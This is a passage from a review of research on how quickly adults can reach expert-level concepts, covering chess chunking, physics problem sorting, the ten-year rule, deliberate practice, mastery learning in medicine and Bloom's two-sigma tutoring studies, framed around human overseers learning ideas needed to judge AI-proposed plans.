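# How fast adults can acquire expert-level concepts: the evidence on accelerated expertise

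## Concepts, expertise and how the time to reach them is measured

Accelerated expertise is the attempt to shorten the time people need to perform as well as experienced practitioners in a field. Psychologists, education researchers and military trainers have worked on it. *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2010) bases its recommendations on a review of that research and on a working meeting.

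Research on how fast adults can learn expert concepts has a new application in overseeing advanced AI systems. If an AI system proposes a plan that rests on ideas unfamiliar to the person who must judge it, that person can refuse the plan, approve it on trust, or learn the ideas first. Whether learning them is practical depends on how long the teaching takes, and research on human learning seems to support answers from an afternoon to a decade. Much of that disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

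### One concept, a working job or the top of a field

A concept is a unit of knowledge that lets a person classify, predict or decide correctly in cases they have not seen before. A person can learn a single concept quickly. Working proficiency, the ability to do the ordinary work of a field without supervision, requires much more learning because it involves knowing many concepts and using them together. Top performance means competing with the best people in the world, as chess grandmasters and concert soloists do.

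The old craft ranks make similar distinctions. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, describes a journeyman as someone who works reliably without supervision, and an expert as a journeyman whose judgments are accurate and who can handle difficult cases. "Expert-level" performance is close to this expert rank. It means doing tasks typical of the field as well as recognised, experienced practitioners do, but not necessarily at a world-class level.

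The time required varies widely. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, cite ten years of deliberate practice (practice designed to improve specific weaknesses) to reach world-class level in chess or music. They add that physics students may manage some expert-like tasks after one semester, because introductory mechanics is a small domain. They compare these students to language learners, who may soon master the alphabet and basic sentences but need far longer to master the literature.

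Working proficiency falls somewhere in between, depending on the work. In *A Cognitive Skills Research Framework for Complex Operational Environments*, a report for the US Army, Neville, Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguish routine procedural work from complex cognitive skill. They think an initial course with periodic refreshers may be enough for routine jobs, but are unsure that it is enough for complex ones. They note that people in chess, radiology, music and sport keep improving over many thousands of hours.

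So a successful one-hour lesson is not evidence against the ten-year figure, and that figure is a poor guide to how long an overseer would need to learn a single idea.

### What experts have that novices lack

The classic evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but are much better at picking out the right ones to consider. He also found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After one look at a middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished,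 and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

Their explanation is that a master sees chunks, which are familiar patterns that an expert recognises as single units, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, five items cover more than twenty pieces. Random boards contain few familiar patterns, so the master has to remember them almost piece by piece. Three players are a very small sample, though their scores on a second set of positions (81%, 49% and 33% correct) agreed closely with de Groot's. In a later paper, *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon again found that masters use chunks, though their masters' chunks were substantially larger than those of the 1973 master.

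Whether chunks are specific or general matters a good deal for how quickly they can be taught. A teacher can state a handful of general rules in an afternoon, but a learner who needs tens of thousands of specific patterns (the usual estimate for a chess master) presumably has to meet most of them in practice. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested how specific chunks are by showing players mirror images of real positions. Mirroring keeps every attack and defence between pieces and changes only where the pieces stand. Players recalled the mirrored positions less well, which should not have happened if chunks recorded only the relations between pieces. In the researchers' computer simulation, which stored patterns together with their locations, recall fell from about 65% on normal boards to about 53% when left and right were swapped. They took this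 as evidence that chunks record particular patterns in particular places, though they allowed that players may also have some more general knowledge.

Expertise in physics looks more conceptual. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and both sorted consistently when they repeated the task. The undergraduates grouped problems by surface features, putting merry-go-rounds with rotating disks and keeping blocks on inclined planes together. The PhD students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved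 with the same law, such as conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer over the first sort, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

Experts differed from novices in what they inferred from a problem's words, not in which words they noticed. When Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the graduate students' choices were nearly always a subset of the novices'. In a think-aloud study, two physicists explained their choice of method by features that were not in the problem text, such as "no external forces" or a "before and after situation". The two novices almost never mentioned such features.

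Experts also know when a rule applies and when it fails. One expert, given three minutes to say everything she could about inclined-plane problems, began with Newton's force laws and conservation of energy and gave the conditions for using each. A novice listed angles, masses and coefficients of friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without connecting it to a method of solution. Another expert separated problems in which mechanical energy stays constant from those in which friction or some other force dissipates it. A student who has learned only that "energy is conserved" will get problems of the second kind wrong without realizing it. Knowing when a rule applies may be the most important part of a concept for someone checking another person's reasoning. However, these observations come from two studies, each with only two experts and two novices.

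The main contrast between novices and experts is also weaker in larger samples. Mason and Singh gave a similar sorting task to 403 introductory students, 21 physics graduate students and seven professors. Introductory students on the calculus-based course overlapped heavily with the graduate students, while the professors did much better than both groups. None of the eight novices in the 1981 study used Newton's second law as a category. In the weaker of Mason and Singh's two course types, 18% of one class did so on the seven problems that survive from the original study. Sorting by principle therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and some beginners do a fair amount of it within a single course.

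### Two ways to measure speed

A researcher can measure how long each learner takes to reach a fixed standard, or how well each learner scores after a fixed time. Chase and Simon did both. After one five-second look at a chess board, the master scored four times as high as the beginner. The master needed three or four looks to reproduce the board perfectly, the amateur needed one or two more than the master, and the beginner needed as many as 14.

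Only the first method directly measures time to expertise, meaning the hours or years of study and practice a learner needs to reach a stated standard. It is also more expensive, because the study must continue until the slow learners reach that standard. If learners drop out, a course can look faster than it is. Most experiments in education therefore fix the time and compare scores.

The choice of time unit matters too. Ten years of preparation might contain 2,000 hours of practice or 20,000, and most of a year in a job is not spent studying. Researchers who work with teaching software often count practice opportunities instead, meaning the times a student has to use a given skill. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) studied 27 datasets from such software and found that students start with very different amounts of knowledge but improve at remarkably similar rates per opportunity. Simpson,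 Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, reported strong support for the finding from another large sample. Lee, Domingue and colleagues (2026), in *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited*, refitted the same statistical model to practice records cut off at various points and found that the estimated rates depend on how much practice the analyst includes.

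The data come from school and college courses and, as Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* explains, from software that keeps students answering questions and gives them immediate feedback. They are weak grounds for expecting the same regularity in a professional training course. Still, the finding is a reason to ask what learners knew on the first day, because a course can get people to a standard quickly either by teaching well or by admitting people who are already close to it.

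### What an effect size does and does not say

When researchers fix the time and compare scores, they usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of scores.

Effect size = (average of the trained group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose two groups study statistics for 20 hours, one with the usual lessons and one with a new method. On the final test, the usual group averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the new group averages 80. The effect size is (80 − 60) ÷ 10 = 2, which education researchers also call "two sigma". If scores follow a bell curve, about 98% of the usual group scores below 80, so the new method has in effect moved the average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 98th. An effect size of 1 would have moved that learner to about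 the 84th percentile, and 0.5 to about the 69th.

It is tempting to read an effect of 2 as "twice as fast", but nothing in the formula refers to time. To get from points to hours one has to know how quickly the usual group would have gone on improving after its 20 hours, and the same effect size fits very different answers:

| Usual group's progress after hour 20 | Total hours to reach 80 points | How much faster the new method was |
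|---|---|---|
| 4 points an hour | 25 | 1.25 times |
| 1 point an hour | 40 | 2 times |
| 1 point every 4 hours | 100 | 5 times |
| Stops improving at 75 points | Never | No ratio exists |

Effect size also depends on how widely scores are spread. If the learners had been a more mixed group, with a standard deviation of 20, the same 20-point gain would have given an effect size of 1. Hand-picked trainees with similar backgrounds tend to have a narrow spread of scores, which makes any given gain look larger.

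Some evaluators convert effect sizes into time. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) gives the example of a school programme with an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, which might be presented as 1.22 years of learning in one year. That conversion is correct only if pupils normally gain about 0.6 of a standard deviation a year. If they normally gain 0.25, the same effect becomes about 1.5 years. RAND regards the metric as seriously flawed. Researchers at the University at Buffalo have proposed a version that allows for different rates of growth at different ages, using national surveys that followed American pupils through school. Norms for yearly growth rarely exist for adults learning a profession, so a claim that a course saved them years needs a direct comparison, either with learners who continued until they reached the same score or with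 practitioners whose experience is known.

### Four checks on any claim of fast learning

The first check is which groups the researchers compared. The same trainees can look impressive beside people who had no training, ordinary beside people who spent the same hours on a good conventional course, and weak beside practitioners. Researchers can also use the label "expert" for very different people. The experts in the 1981 sorting study were mostly graduate students, and professors would have been a much higher standard.

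Test scores also depend on how closely the test matches the training. People who practise one kind of question usually get better at that kind, and a test written by a course's designers may include few others. Stronger chess players tend to be better at rebuilding a board position from memory, but a course that drilled people in this task could raise their scores on it without making them better at chess.

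A test may also fail to require transfer, which means using what one has learned on problems that differ from those in training. The second study by Chi and colleagues shows how to build a test that does require it. They wrote 20 problems in which the surface story and the underlying law varied separately, including two that were identical except for the final question. Some problems mentioned energy but had to be solved with conservation of momentum, and a student who had completed one mechanics course classified these as energy problems. That student might have seemed to understand the concept on ordinary textbook exercises, where the wording usually hints at the chapter.

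The last check is retention, or how much remains after a delay without practice. Many studies test people only on the final day. Forgetting may even have affected the physics results. Mason and Singh suggest that the eight volunteers who served as novices in 1981 did so much worse than Mason and Singh's own students partly because the volunteers may no longer have been taking the course. An overseer who learns an idea in March and has to judge a plan in September needs a course whose designers tested retention months later.

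## Chess masters and violinists: the ten-year rule and deliberate practice

The longest estimates of time to expertise come from chess and classical music. Psychologists who study these fields often cite the ten-year rule, the claim that about ten years of intense preparation precede top performance. If the rule reflects a limit on how fast people can learn, no course will produce top performers in a year or two, but better training might shorten the time if the rule only reflects how chess players and musicians usually spend their youth.

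### Where the ten-year rule came from

Simon and Chase (1973) proposed the ten-year rule in an article for *American Scientist*. They knew of no one, not even Bobby Fischer, who had become a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense involvement in the game. They also guessed that a master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours on chess, and a class A player (a strong club player) 1,000 to 5,000. Writers often quote the decade and the 10,000 to 50,000 hours together, but the hours were for masters, who rank well below grandmasters.

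In the 1980s the psychologist John Hayes looked for the same pattern among 76 well-known composers. He counted the years between the start of their musical training and each work that had since been recorded several times. Of more than 500 such works, only three came before the tenth year, in years eight and nine. For painters he found a shorter delay of about six years. But Hayes measured lasting fame, which is a much higher standard than competence. Many of the composers also began as small children, so their age may explain some of the delay.

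Simon came to believe that mastering any field takes roughly a decade of heavy work. *The Expert Mind*, an article in *Scientific American*, suggests that prodigies such as Mozart and Gauss could fit this rule because they may have started earlier and worked harder than others. But if harder work can make up for missing years, the amount of work matters more than the number of years. That weakens the rule, because a determined learner could then master a field in less than a decade.

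*The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) lists several players who became grandmasters in less than ten years. Fischer is barely an exception, since he achieved his first grandmaster result nine years after learning the game. Ruslan Ponomariov started at seven and won the title at 14. Magnus Carlsen won it at 13 and said he had hardly played before he was eight, which leaves about five years. The *Scientific American* article suggests that computers made this possible by letting children study far more master games and play strong opponents whenever they liked. These players are among the most gifted in the world, so we can't infer from their records what an ordinary learner could do, but the records do show that even grandmasters don't always need a decade.

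### What fills the hours

If expertise in chess consists largely of stored patterns, one can estimate how long the storing takes. The usual figure is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, and psychologists have estimated that a person needs about eight seconds to memorise a new one:

50,000 chunks × 8 seconds = 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours

At full-time hours, that is less than three weeks.

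Both inputs are uncertain. The eight seconds come from experiments on rote verbal learning. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon built this figure into CHREST, their computer model of chess memory, and allowed two seconds for adding information to an existing chunk. The 50,000 began as an order-of-magnitude estimate, with a range of 10,000 to 100,000. In their paper on distorted positions, Gobet and Simon compare it to the vocabulary of a college-educated person. They also discuss the psychologist Dennis Holding's objection that the number is too high. The total falls by half if players use one chunk for the same pattern in white and in black, and it falls further if they recognise the pattern anywhere on the board. The mirror-image experiments described earlier count against the strong form of his view.

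The number could also be too low. To match the recall of human players, CHREST needed about 500 chunks for a class A player, 10,000 for an expert (the rank just below master) and 300,000 for a master. Gobet and Simon chose these sizes to fit the recall scores and say they have no strong independent evidence for how many chunks masters hold. Even 300,000 chunks would take a modest time to store. The times in the last column below are based on a player adding to each chunk four times, with each addition taking two seconds.

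| Chunks | Hours at 8 seconds each | Hours with four additions to each chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 | 44 |
| 50,000 | 111 | 222 |
| 100,000 | 222 | 444 |
| 300,000 | 667 | 1,333 |

The masters Gobet and Campitelli surveyed reported an average of about 11,000 hours of practice. Storage would take up about 1% of that time if it requires 111 hours, or 12% if it requires 1,333.

Players probably need the rest of the time partly because new patterns become hard to find. In the simulations with distorted positions, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling of that number added about the same number of percentage points. Players learn the common patterns early, and then have to go through many familiar positions to meet an unfamiliar one. They also forget patterns, which the calculation assumes they never do.

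A stored pattern is also of little use until the player knows how to respond to it. CHREST can rebuild a position, but it does not represent threats or plans. Some structures also take longer to learn. Gobet and Simon think that a template, a large chunk with blanks that a player can fill in quickly, takes at least several minutes to learn and possibly much longer. Finally, players spend much of their time playing. More than half of the practice hours in the Argentinian survey involved other people, including tournament games, and a game that lasts a whole afternoon may contain only a few positions worth learning from.

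How much training can be shortened depends on how the hours divide among these activities. A teacher can cut the time spent searching for instructive positions by choosing them in advance. It is less clear whether a teacher can do much to reduce the time it takes to develop judgement. *The role of practice in chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2007) reports that reading chess books and using databases of games were important for reaching a high level, while playing against computer programs was not. This offers some encouragement, because books and databases are concentrated collections of good examples, but ambitious players may simply be more inclined to use them.

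### Some masters needed eight times as much practice as others

Gobet and Campitelli tested the estimate of 10,000 to 50,000 hours. They gave questionnaires to 104 players in Buenos Aires, from weak amateurs to three grandmasters. Each player wrote down how many hours a week they had studied alone, and how many with others, in every year since taking up the game. The researchers multiplied the weekly hours by 52 and added up the years. They then used old rating lists to find when each player reached a rating of 2200 on chess's Elo scale, the usual threshold for a master.

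For the 34 players with usable records, the results were:

| Practice before reaching master level | Average hours | Fastest player | Slowest player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4,325 | 728 | 16,120 |
| With others, including tournaments | 6,727 | 1,612 | 14,196 |
| Total | 11,053 | 3,016 | 23,608 |

The average is near the bottom of Simon and Chase's range, but the slowest player needed about eight times as many hours as the fastest, or 22 times as many counting only solitary study. Other players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The average excludes these players, so it understates the hours a randomly chosen beginner should expect to need.

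The psychologist David Hambrick and his colleagues found a similar spread when they reanalysed six studies of chess players. The Wilson Quarterly (2013) reports that more than 20% of the best players in their data had become masters in 5,000 hours or fewer.

Some of this variation must be error, because few people can remember how many hours a week they studied chess at age 14, and multiplying by 52 assumes they studied every week of the year. But the errors would have to be very large to turn a common requirement of 10,000 hours into a range from 3,000 to 23,000. A fixed number of hours is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular person will need. An organisation that wants ten experts quickly might do better to start with thirty people and watch who progresses than to set aside 10,000 hours for each of ten.

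The survey also suggests that practice has diminishing returns. In Gobet and Campitelli's statistical model, a tenfold increase in hours of practice with others was associated with a rise of 243 rating points, so the gain from 100 to 1,000 hours was about the same as the gain from 1,000 to 10,000. A learner who can stop a little short of the top may therefore avoid most of the practice hours.

### The Berlin violinists and the 10,000 hours

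The Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that researchers had been counting the wrong hours and should count deliberate practice, which is work on specific weaknesses, with feedback and repetition, usually set by a teacher. A violinist who plays the same four difficult bars for half an hour, listening for one fault, is practicing deliberately, but a chess player who enjoys a casual game every evening is not. Ericsson described it as effortful and not much fun, and thought people could keep it up for only a few hours a day.

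Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published the main evidence for this view in 1993. They asked professors at a music academy in West Berlin to name the violin students most likely to have careers as international soloists, and recruited ten of these "best" students. The researchers compared them with ten "good" students from the same department and ten students training to be music teachers, for whom the academy had lower entry standards. Each student kept a diary for a week and estimated in interviews how much they had practised alone each year since taking up the violin, at about age eight on average in all three groups.

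According to the diaries, the best and good students both practised alone for about 24 hours a week, compared with about nine for the future teachers. But by their own estimates, the best students had practised more by age 18, averaging 7,410 hours, compared with 5,301 for the good students and 3,420 for the future teachers. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that much of what people regard as talent results from at least ten years of intense practice.

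This is suggestive, but it does not show that practice made the difference, because nobody assigned children to practise more or less. Children who improve quickly may enjoy practising more, and may get better teachers and more encouragement from their parents. With only ten students in each group, a few unusual people could also have shifted the averages. The researchers had no diaries from childhood, so the totals depend on memory.

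The 10,000-hour figure comes from the same data, in which the best students had averaged a little over 10,000 hours of practice by age 20. Malcolm Gladwell turned this into a general rule in his bestseller *Outliers* (2008). *Is the 10,000 hour theory accurate?* (Shea, 2011) sums up the rule as a promise that 10,000 hours of coding or golf could turn you into Bill Gates or Tiger Woods. Ericsson objected that the figure was an average, so many of the best students had reached their level with less practice. He also saw nothing special about age 20. The students were very promising, but they were not yet international soloists, and most would practise for many thousands of hours more before they won a major competition.

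### How much of the difference practice explains

Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the theory more broadly in 2014. They combined 88 studies that measured both practice and performance, and calculated how much of the variance in performance (the differences between people) practice statistically explained. They reported 26% for games, 21% for music, 18% for sport, 4% for education and less than 1% for professions. The relationship was weaker in studies where people logged their practice than in those where they recalled it in interviews, which is a reason for caution about the Berlin totals.

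Practice may explain somewhat more of the variance in chess alone. *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned* (Bainbridge, 2014) reports that it accounted for 34% in Hambrick's reanalysis of the six chess studies.

In 2019 Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study with 39 violinists in three groups. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to. The least accomplished group had again practised much less than the other two, but the best violinists had not practised more than the good ones. Practice accounted for about 26% of the variance, roughly half the figure Macnamara and Maitra calculated from the original data. That is still a large effect, but other causes could explain much of the remaining variance.

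In a 2019 paper with Kyle Harwell, Ericsson replied that the 2014 analysis had included many activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice, such as group training and lessons not tailored to the individual. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies they considered valid, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they corrected for errors in people's estimates.

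Ericsson was right that attending a lecture differs from correcting one's own mistakes, but his definition of deliberate practice shifted. In 1993 he measured it as solitary practice, while later he put more weight on a teacher who designs the exercises. Macnamara and Maitra measured both and found that teacher-designed practice did not predict performance any better than solitary practice. The increase from 29% to 61% also depends entirely on how unreliable one assumes people's memories to be.

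The chess evidence on teachers is mixed too. Players in Buenos Aires who had ever been coached had ratings 168 points higher than others with the same amount of group practice, though this may be because good players attract coaches. Burgoyne and colleagues (2019) tested Ericsson's claim that formal instruction makes serious chess study more effective and found no support for it.

These percentages do not measure how long it takes to become an expert. If every violinist in a sample had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though they all needed it to learn to play. Similarly, the figure of less than 1% for professions does not show that training professionals is pointless. It could mean that practice makes little difference to professional work, but it could also mean that the few available studies measured practice or performance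 badly.

The two sides agree that deliberate practice is necessary for high performance. Harris and Eccles (2021), who are sympathetic to Ericsson, write in *Training Derived from Expert Performers* that researchers accept this. Hambrick and his colleagues accept it too, but call deliberate practice "not even close to sufficient" (quoted by the British Psychological Society). They think starting age, intelligence, working memory, personality and genes also matter.

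### Does an adult start too late?

Starting age is the most worrying of these for anyone who plans to train adults. Among the players in Buenos Aires, about one in four of those who took up chess seriously by age 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with about one in 55 of those who started later. Extra years of practice do not explain the whole difference, because players who started younger still had higher ratings when Gobet and Campitelli controlled for total hours. Burgoyne and colleagues also found a small advantage for early starters after controlling for experience, but an older study by Neil Charness and colleagues found none.

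Starting chess late seems to have made world-class play very unlikely but expert play only somewhat less likely. In Buenos Aires, about 76% of the early starters and about 55% of those who started after 12 reached a rating of 2000. That is the level of a strong national player, two or three hundred points above an ordinary good club player. However, most of these late starters began as teenagers rather than adults, and the survey left out people who tried chess at 30 and gave up.

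Late starters can even be quicker. Gobet and Campitelli describe data that Nikolai Krogius collected on grandmasters and international masters. Players who learned chess at about six and a half took an average of 16.3 years to achieve their first grandmaster result, while those who learned at about thirteen and a half took 11.7 years. The early group still got there at a younger age, and the late group may have contained only unusually gifted players, since such data leave out people who started at 13 and never became masters. But the early group probably took longer partly because they were still growing up.

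Arne Güllich and colleagues also question the value of early specialisation in a 2025 review in *Science* of evidence on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. They found that outstanding young performers and world-class adults were mostly different people. The young performers had typically practised one discipline intensively and progressed fast, whereas the world-class adults had typically practised their main discipline less when young, practised other disciplines more, and improved more gradually.

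This might mean that broad early experience helps people later on, or it could come from looking only at people who succeeded. If people can reach the top through great aptitude, very heavy practice or a mixture of the two, those at the top who practised less will tend to have more aptitude. Heavy practice will then look unhelpful even if it helped everyone who did it. In either case, the comparison is between careers that lasted decades, so it gives no reason to think that an adult with a year to learn a subject should spend part of it on something else.

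### Physicians who reached a standard in three hours

Chess players and violinists mostly begin as children and have no deadline for becoming experts. Doctors in training are adults whose hospitals need them to become competent soon, and some have learned specific skills very quickly. McGaghie, Wayne and colleagues (2021), in *Deliberate Practice and Mastery Learning Contributions to Medical Education and Improved Healthcare*, describe a series of courses that combine deliberate practice with mastery learning, in which learners must pass a test on each unit before starting the next. All learners must meet the same standard, though some may take longer than others.

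One course taught lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues began by testing 58 first-year internal medicine residents (doctors in postgraduate training) on a mannequin, using a 21-step checklist. Only one met the passing score set by a panel of experts. The residents then took a three-hour course in which they practised on the mannequin, received feedback on their mistakes and tried again. Afterwards 55 of the 58 passed, and the other three passed after less than an hour of extra practice.

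The comparison group was 36 neurology residents from other hospitals. They were in their second to fourth years of postgraduate training and had done the procedure on real patients. Only two passed.

The comparison between three hours of good training and years of experience is not quite fair. The internal medicine residents had received feedback on the same checklist that the researchers used for the final test, whereas a neurologist might do the procedure safely in a slightly different way and lose points. The neurology residents were also volunteers still in training, not recognised experts, and the researchers did not assign doctors to the two groups at random. Still, nearly half of the neurology residents could not state the correct place to insert the needle, and more than 40% could not list the routine tests to order on the fluid. Unfamiliarity with a checklist doesn't explain these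 large gaps, which evidently nobody had noticed or corrected during years on the job.

The approach also works for tasks that depend more on judgement than on manual skill. Sixteen neurology residents learned to identify and manage prolonged seizures, for which a doctor must choose the right drugs and doses under time pressure. Their median score rose from 44% to 94%. When trainers staged an unannounced simulation on the wards up to eight months later, the scores had not fallen significantly. In another course, 79 medical students took a four-hour workshop on breaking bad news to patients. All but six passed at the first attempt, and those six passed after about 45 more minutes of practice. Most of the students had already given bad news to real patients, yet they had done badly on the test before the workshop.

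Residents who had learned advanced cardiac life support to a mastery standard still performed well when researchers assessed them at real cardiac arrests up to 18 months later.

McGaghie and colleagues also report a meta-analysis of 14 studies with 633 learners, which compared simulation training that used deliberate practice with ordinary clinical education. The effect size was 2.0, the same "two sigma" as in the previous section's example, which they call unprecedented in medical education research. But they designed and ran many of these courses, and they wrote their review as a tribute to Ericsson. The effect may also be smaller when measured by outcomes in real patients rather than on a simulator.

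Medical students are unusually able and motivated, and every doctor in these studies already had years of relevant education. The three-hour lumbar puncture course taught one procedure to people who already knew anatomy and had handled patients. But selection does not fully explain the results. Barsuk's group ran a randomised trial with patients who had mechanical heart pumps and the relatives who cared for them, whose education varied widely. Those who received mastery training looked after the equipment better than those who received the usual instruction.

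### "It usually took ten years" and "it cannot take less"

The evidence for the ten-year rule comes almost entirely from records of how long successful people took. These records support the claim that top performers usually prepare for about ten years, but not that nobody could do it faster, because few of the people in them were trying to finish quickly. Children who play chess also go to school, for example, and young violinists have to grow before they can play a full-sized instrument. To show that ten years is a minimum, someone would have to train adults full time with the best available methods and find that they still needed a decade.

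A grandmaster also has to beat other strong players, and a soloist has to be chosen over other violinists, so the time it takes to reach the top depends partly on how long their rivals are willing to practise. If a better method halved the time everyone needed to reach today's level, competitors would keep practising and the level needed to win would rise. A doctor who has to pass a checklist, or an overseer who has to recognise a particular flaw in a plan, faces a standard that stays the same when other people improve.

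The best argument for a lower limit is Ericsson's claim about fatigue. If people can manage only about four hours of deliberate practice a day, they can do at most 1,460 hours a year. At that pace, the 4,325 hours that the average master in Buenos Aires spent studying alone would take about three years. The average of 6,727 hours of games and group practice, done over the same period for another four hours a day, would take about four and a half years. So even an average master might have got there in under five years of full-time work, and the fastest in about a year. This assumes that people learn as much per hour on a crowded schedule as they do when practice is spread over a childhood, which is doubtful. It also leaves out everyone who practised and never became a master.

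Better training could also reduce the number of hours. One method is to study how the best performers do a task and teach that directly. Harris and Eccles describe its use in clearing landmines. Researchers observed how the most skilled mine detector operators worked, which differed from the standard instructions, and built a course around their technique. Operators who had recently completed the normal training more than doubled their performance after taking it, without having to spend years discovering the technique for themselves.

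## Bloom's tutoring experiments and later trials of human and computer tutors

Doctors and mine detector operators learned quickly when a course showed them exactly how to do a task and corrected their mistakes. A private tutor can teach this way in almost any subject. The best-known estimate of how much a tutor helps comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He reported that the average tutored pupil scored two standard deviations above the average pupil in an ordinary class, higher than about 98% of that class. Since few societies could afford a tutor for every child, he challenged researchers to find group teaching methods that worked as well as tutoring.

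People who build teaching software have since made "two sigma" a slogan. The figure is based on two University of Chicago doctoral dissertations, by Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, whose experiments lasted three weeks each.

### What Anania and Burke did

*The Influence of Instructional Conditions on Student Learning and Achievement* (Anania, 1983) describes experiments with all the fourth, fifth and eighth graders at one church-run school in Chicago. Anania randomly assigned the pupils in each grade to three groups. The younger pupils learned probability and the eighth graders learned cartography, topics she chose because the pupils had never studied them and because each lesson builds on earlier ones. Every group had eleven 40-minute lessons, a little over seven hours in all.

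In the conventional classes, a teacher taught everyone together, gave a quiz each week and moved on whatever the scores. The mastery classes had much the same lessons and quizzes, but pupils who scored below 80% got help with the questions they had missed and then took a new version of the quiz. Instead of attending class, the tutored pupils were taught everything by undergraduates training to be teachers, with the same cycle of quiz, help and new quiz but a pass mark of 90%. Anania could not find enough tutors, so only the eighth graders had one each, and the younger pupils shared a tutor in groups of three.

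At the end, everyone took a test on the material taught. The table gives the average scores of the 226 pupils in Anania's results. The effect sizes use the standard deviation of the conventional class.

| Grade and topic | Tutored | Mastery class | Conventional class | Effect of tutoring | Effect of mastery class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probability | 78.2% | 58.5% | 48.1% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 5, probability | 84.8% | 72.8% | 52.6% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
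| 8, cartography | 81.1% | 67.1% | 49.2% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Pupils who shared a tutor did about as well, relative to their classmates, as those who had one to themselves.

The tutored pupils' lead over the conventional classes grew during the course, from about 15 percentage points on the first quiz, before anyone had received extra help, to 30 points on the second. By then the conventional classes had moved on to lessons that depended on ideas many of their pupils had not understood, and in the third week they averaged only about 39%. So part of the two-sigma difference comes from how poorly a class can do when nobody corrects its misunderstandings.

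The experiments also had weaknesses. Anania left out pupils who missed a test, as well as three eighth graders whose tutors were often unprepared or absent. The tutored fifth graders happened to have higher aptitude scores than the conventional class. The final test came the day after the last quiz, so it couldn't measure retention. Burke's experiment gave similar results, but he never published it outside his dissertation.

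### Where the two sigmas came from

The tutored pupils received much more than a tutor, although Bloom presented the result as the effect of tutoring. In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs, reexamined both dissertations and tried to separate the effects of the different parts of the treatment.

The most important factor was feedback followed by another test. The mastery classes had this without a tutor, and von Hippel estimates that they outscored the conventional classes by about 1.1 standard deviations. That leaves about 0.9 of the tutored pupils' two-standard-deviation advantage for everything else. Bloom wrote that tutored pupils needed very little corrective work, but Anania's figures contradict this. After help with their mistakes, her tutored pupils raised their quiz scores by 11 points in the first week, 20 in the second and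 30 in the third.

The remaining 0.9 also reflects differences other than having a tutor. The tutors had been trained to ask leading questions, summarise often and give enough examples of each new idea, but the class teachers had not. Because of the higher pass mark, tutored pupils also began each new topic with fewer gaps in their knowledge than pupils in the mastery classes. Burke's tutored pupils received about an hour more teaching a week than his conventional classes. If his lessons were as long as Anania's, that was about 40% more teaching over the three weeks.

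Anania's first quiz gives another estimate of the effect of tutoring alone, because no pupils had yet received corrective help. Tutored pupils scored 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4 standard deviations above the conventional classes in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades. The average is 0.9, the same as von Hippel's remainder. But two of the three mastery classes also beat the conventional classes, by about 8 points, after essentially the same teaching. Anania suggests that they may have paid more attention because they knew they would have to reach a standard. If the tutored pupils also paid more attention for this reason, the effect of tutoring itself was below 0.9.

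The test also contributed to the large effect, because it covered only what the pupils had studied in those three weeks, and they started with almost no knowledge of the subject. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik in which tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 on broader standardised tests. By that comparison, Anania's and Burke's tutors were about as good as other tutors, and most of the extra effect came from the other parts of the programme.

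A narrow test is appropriate when someone needs to learn one idea, as long as it also requires transfer. Bloom reports that Burke's tutored pupils were two standard deviations ahead on questions that required more than recall, but the weekly quizzes had included questions of that kind.

Bloom also describes a 1979 experiment by Tamar Levin, who taught principles to two groups but had only one practise applying them to a variety of problems. That group did two standard deviations better at applying the principles to new situations. The comparison is lopsided because the other group never practised what the test required. Still, it suggests that learners may be able to do very little with a principle that has only been explained to them.

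### What larger trials of tutoring found

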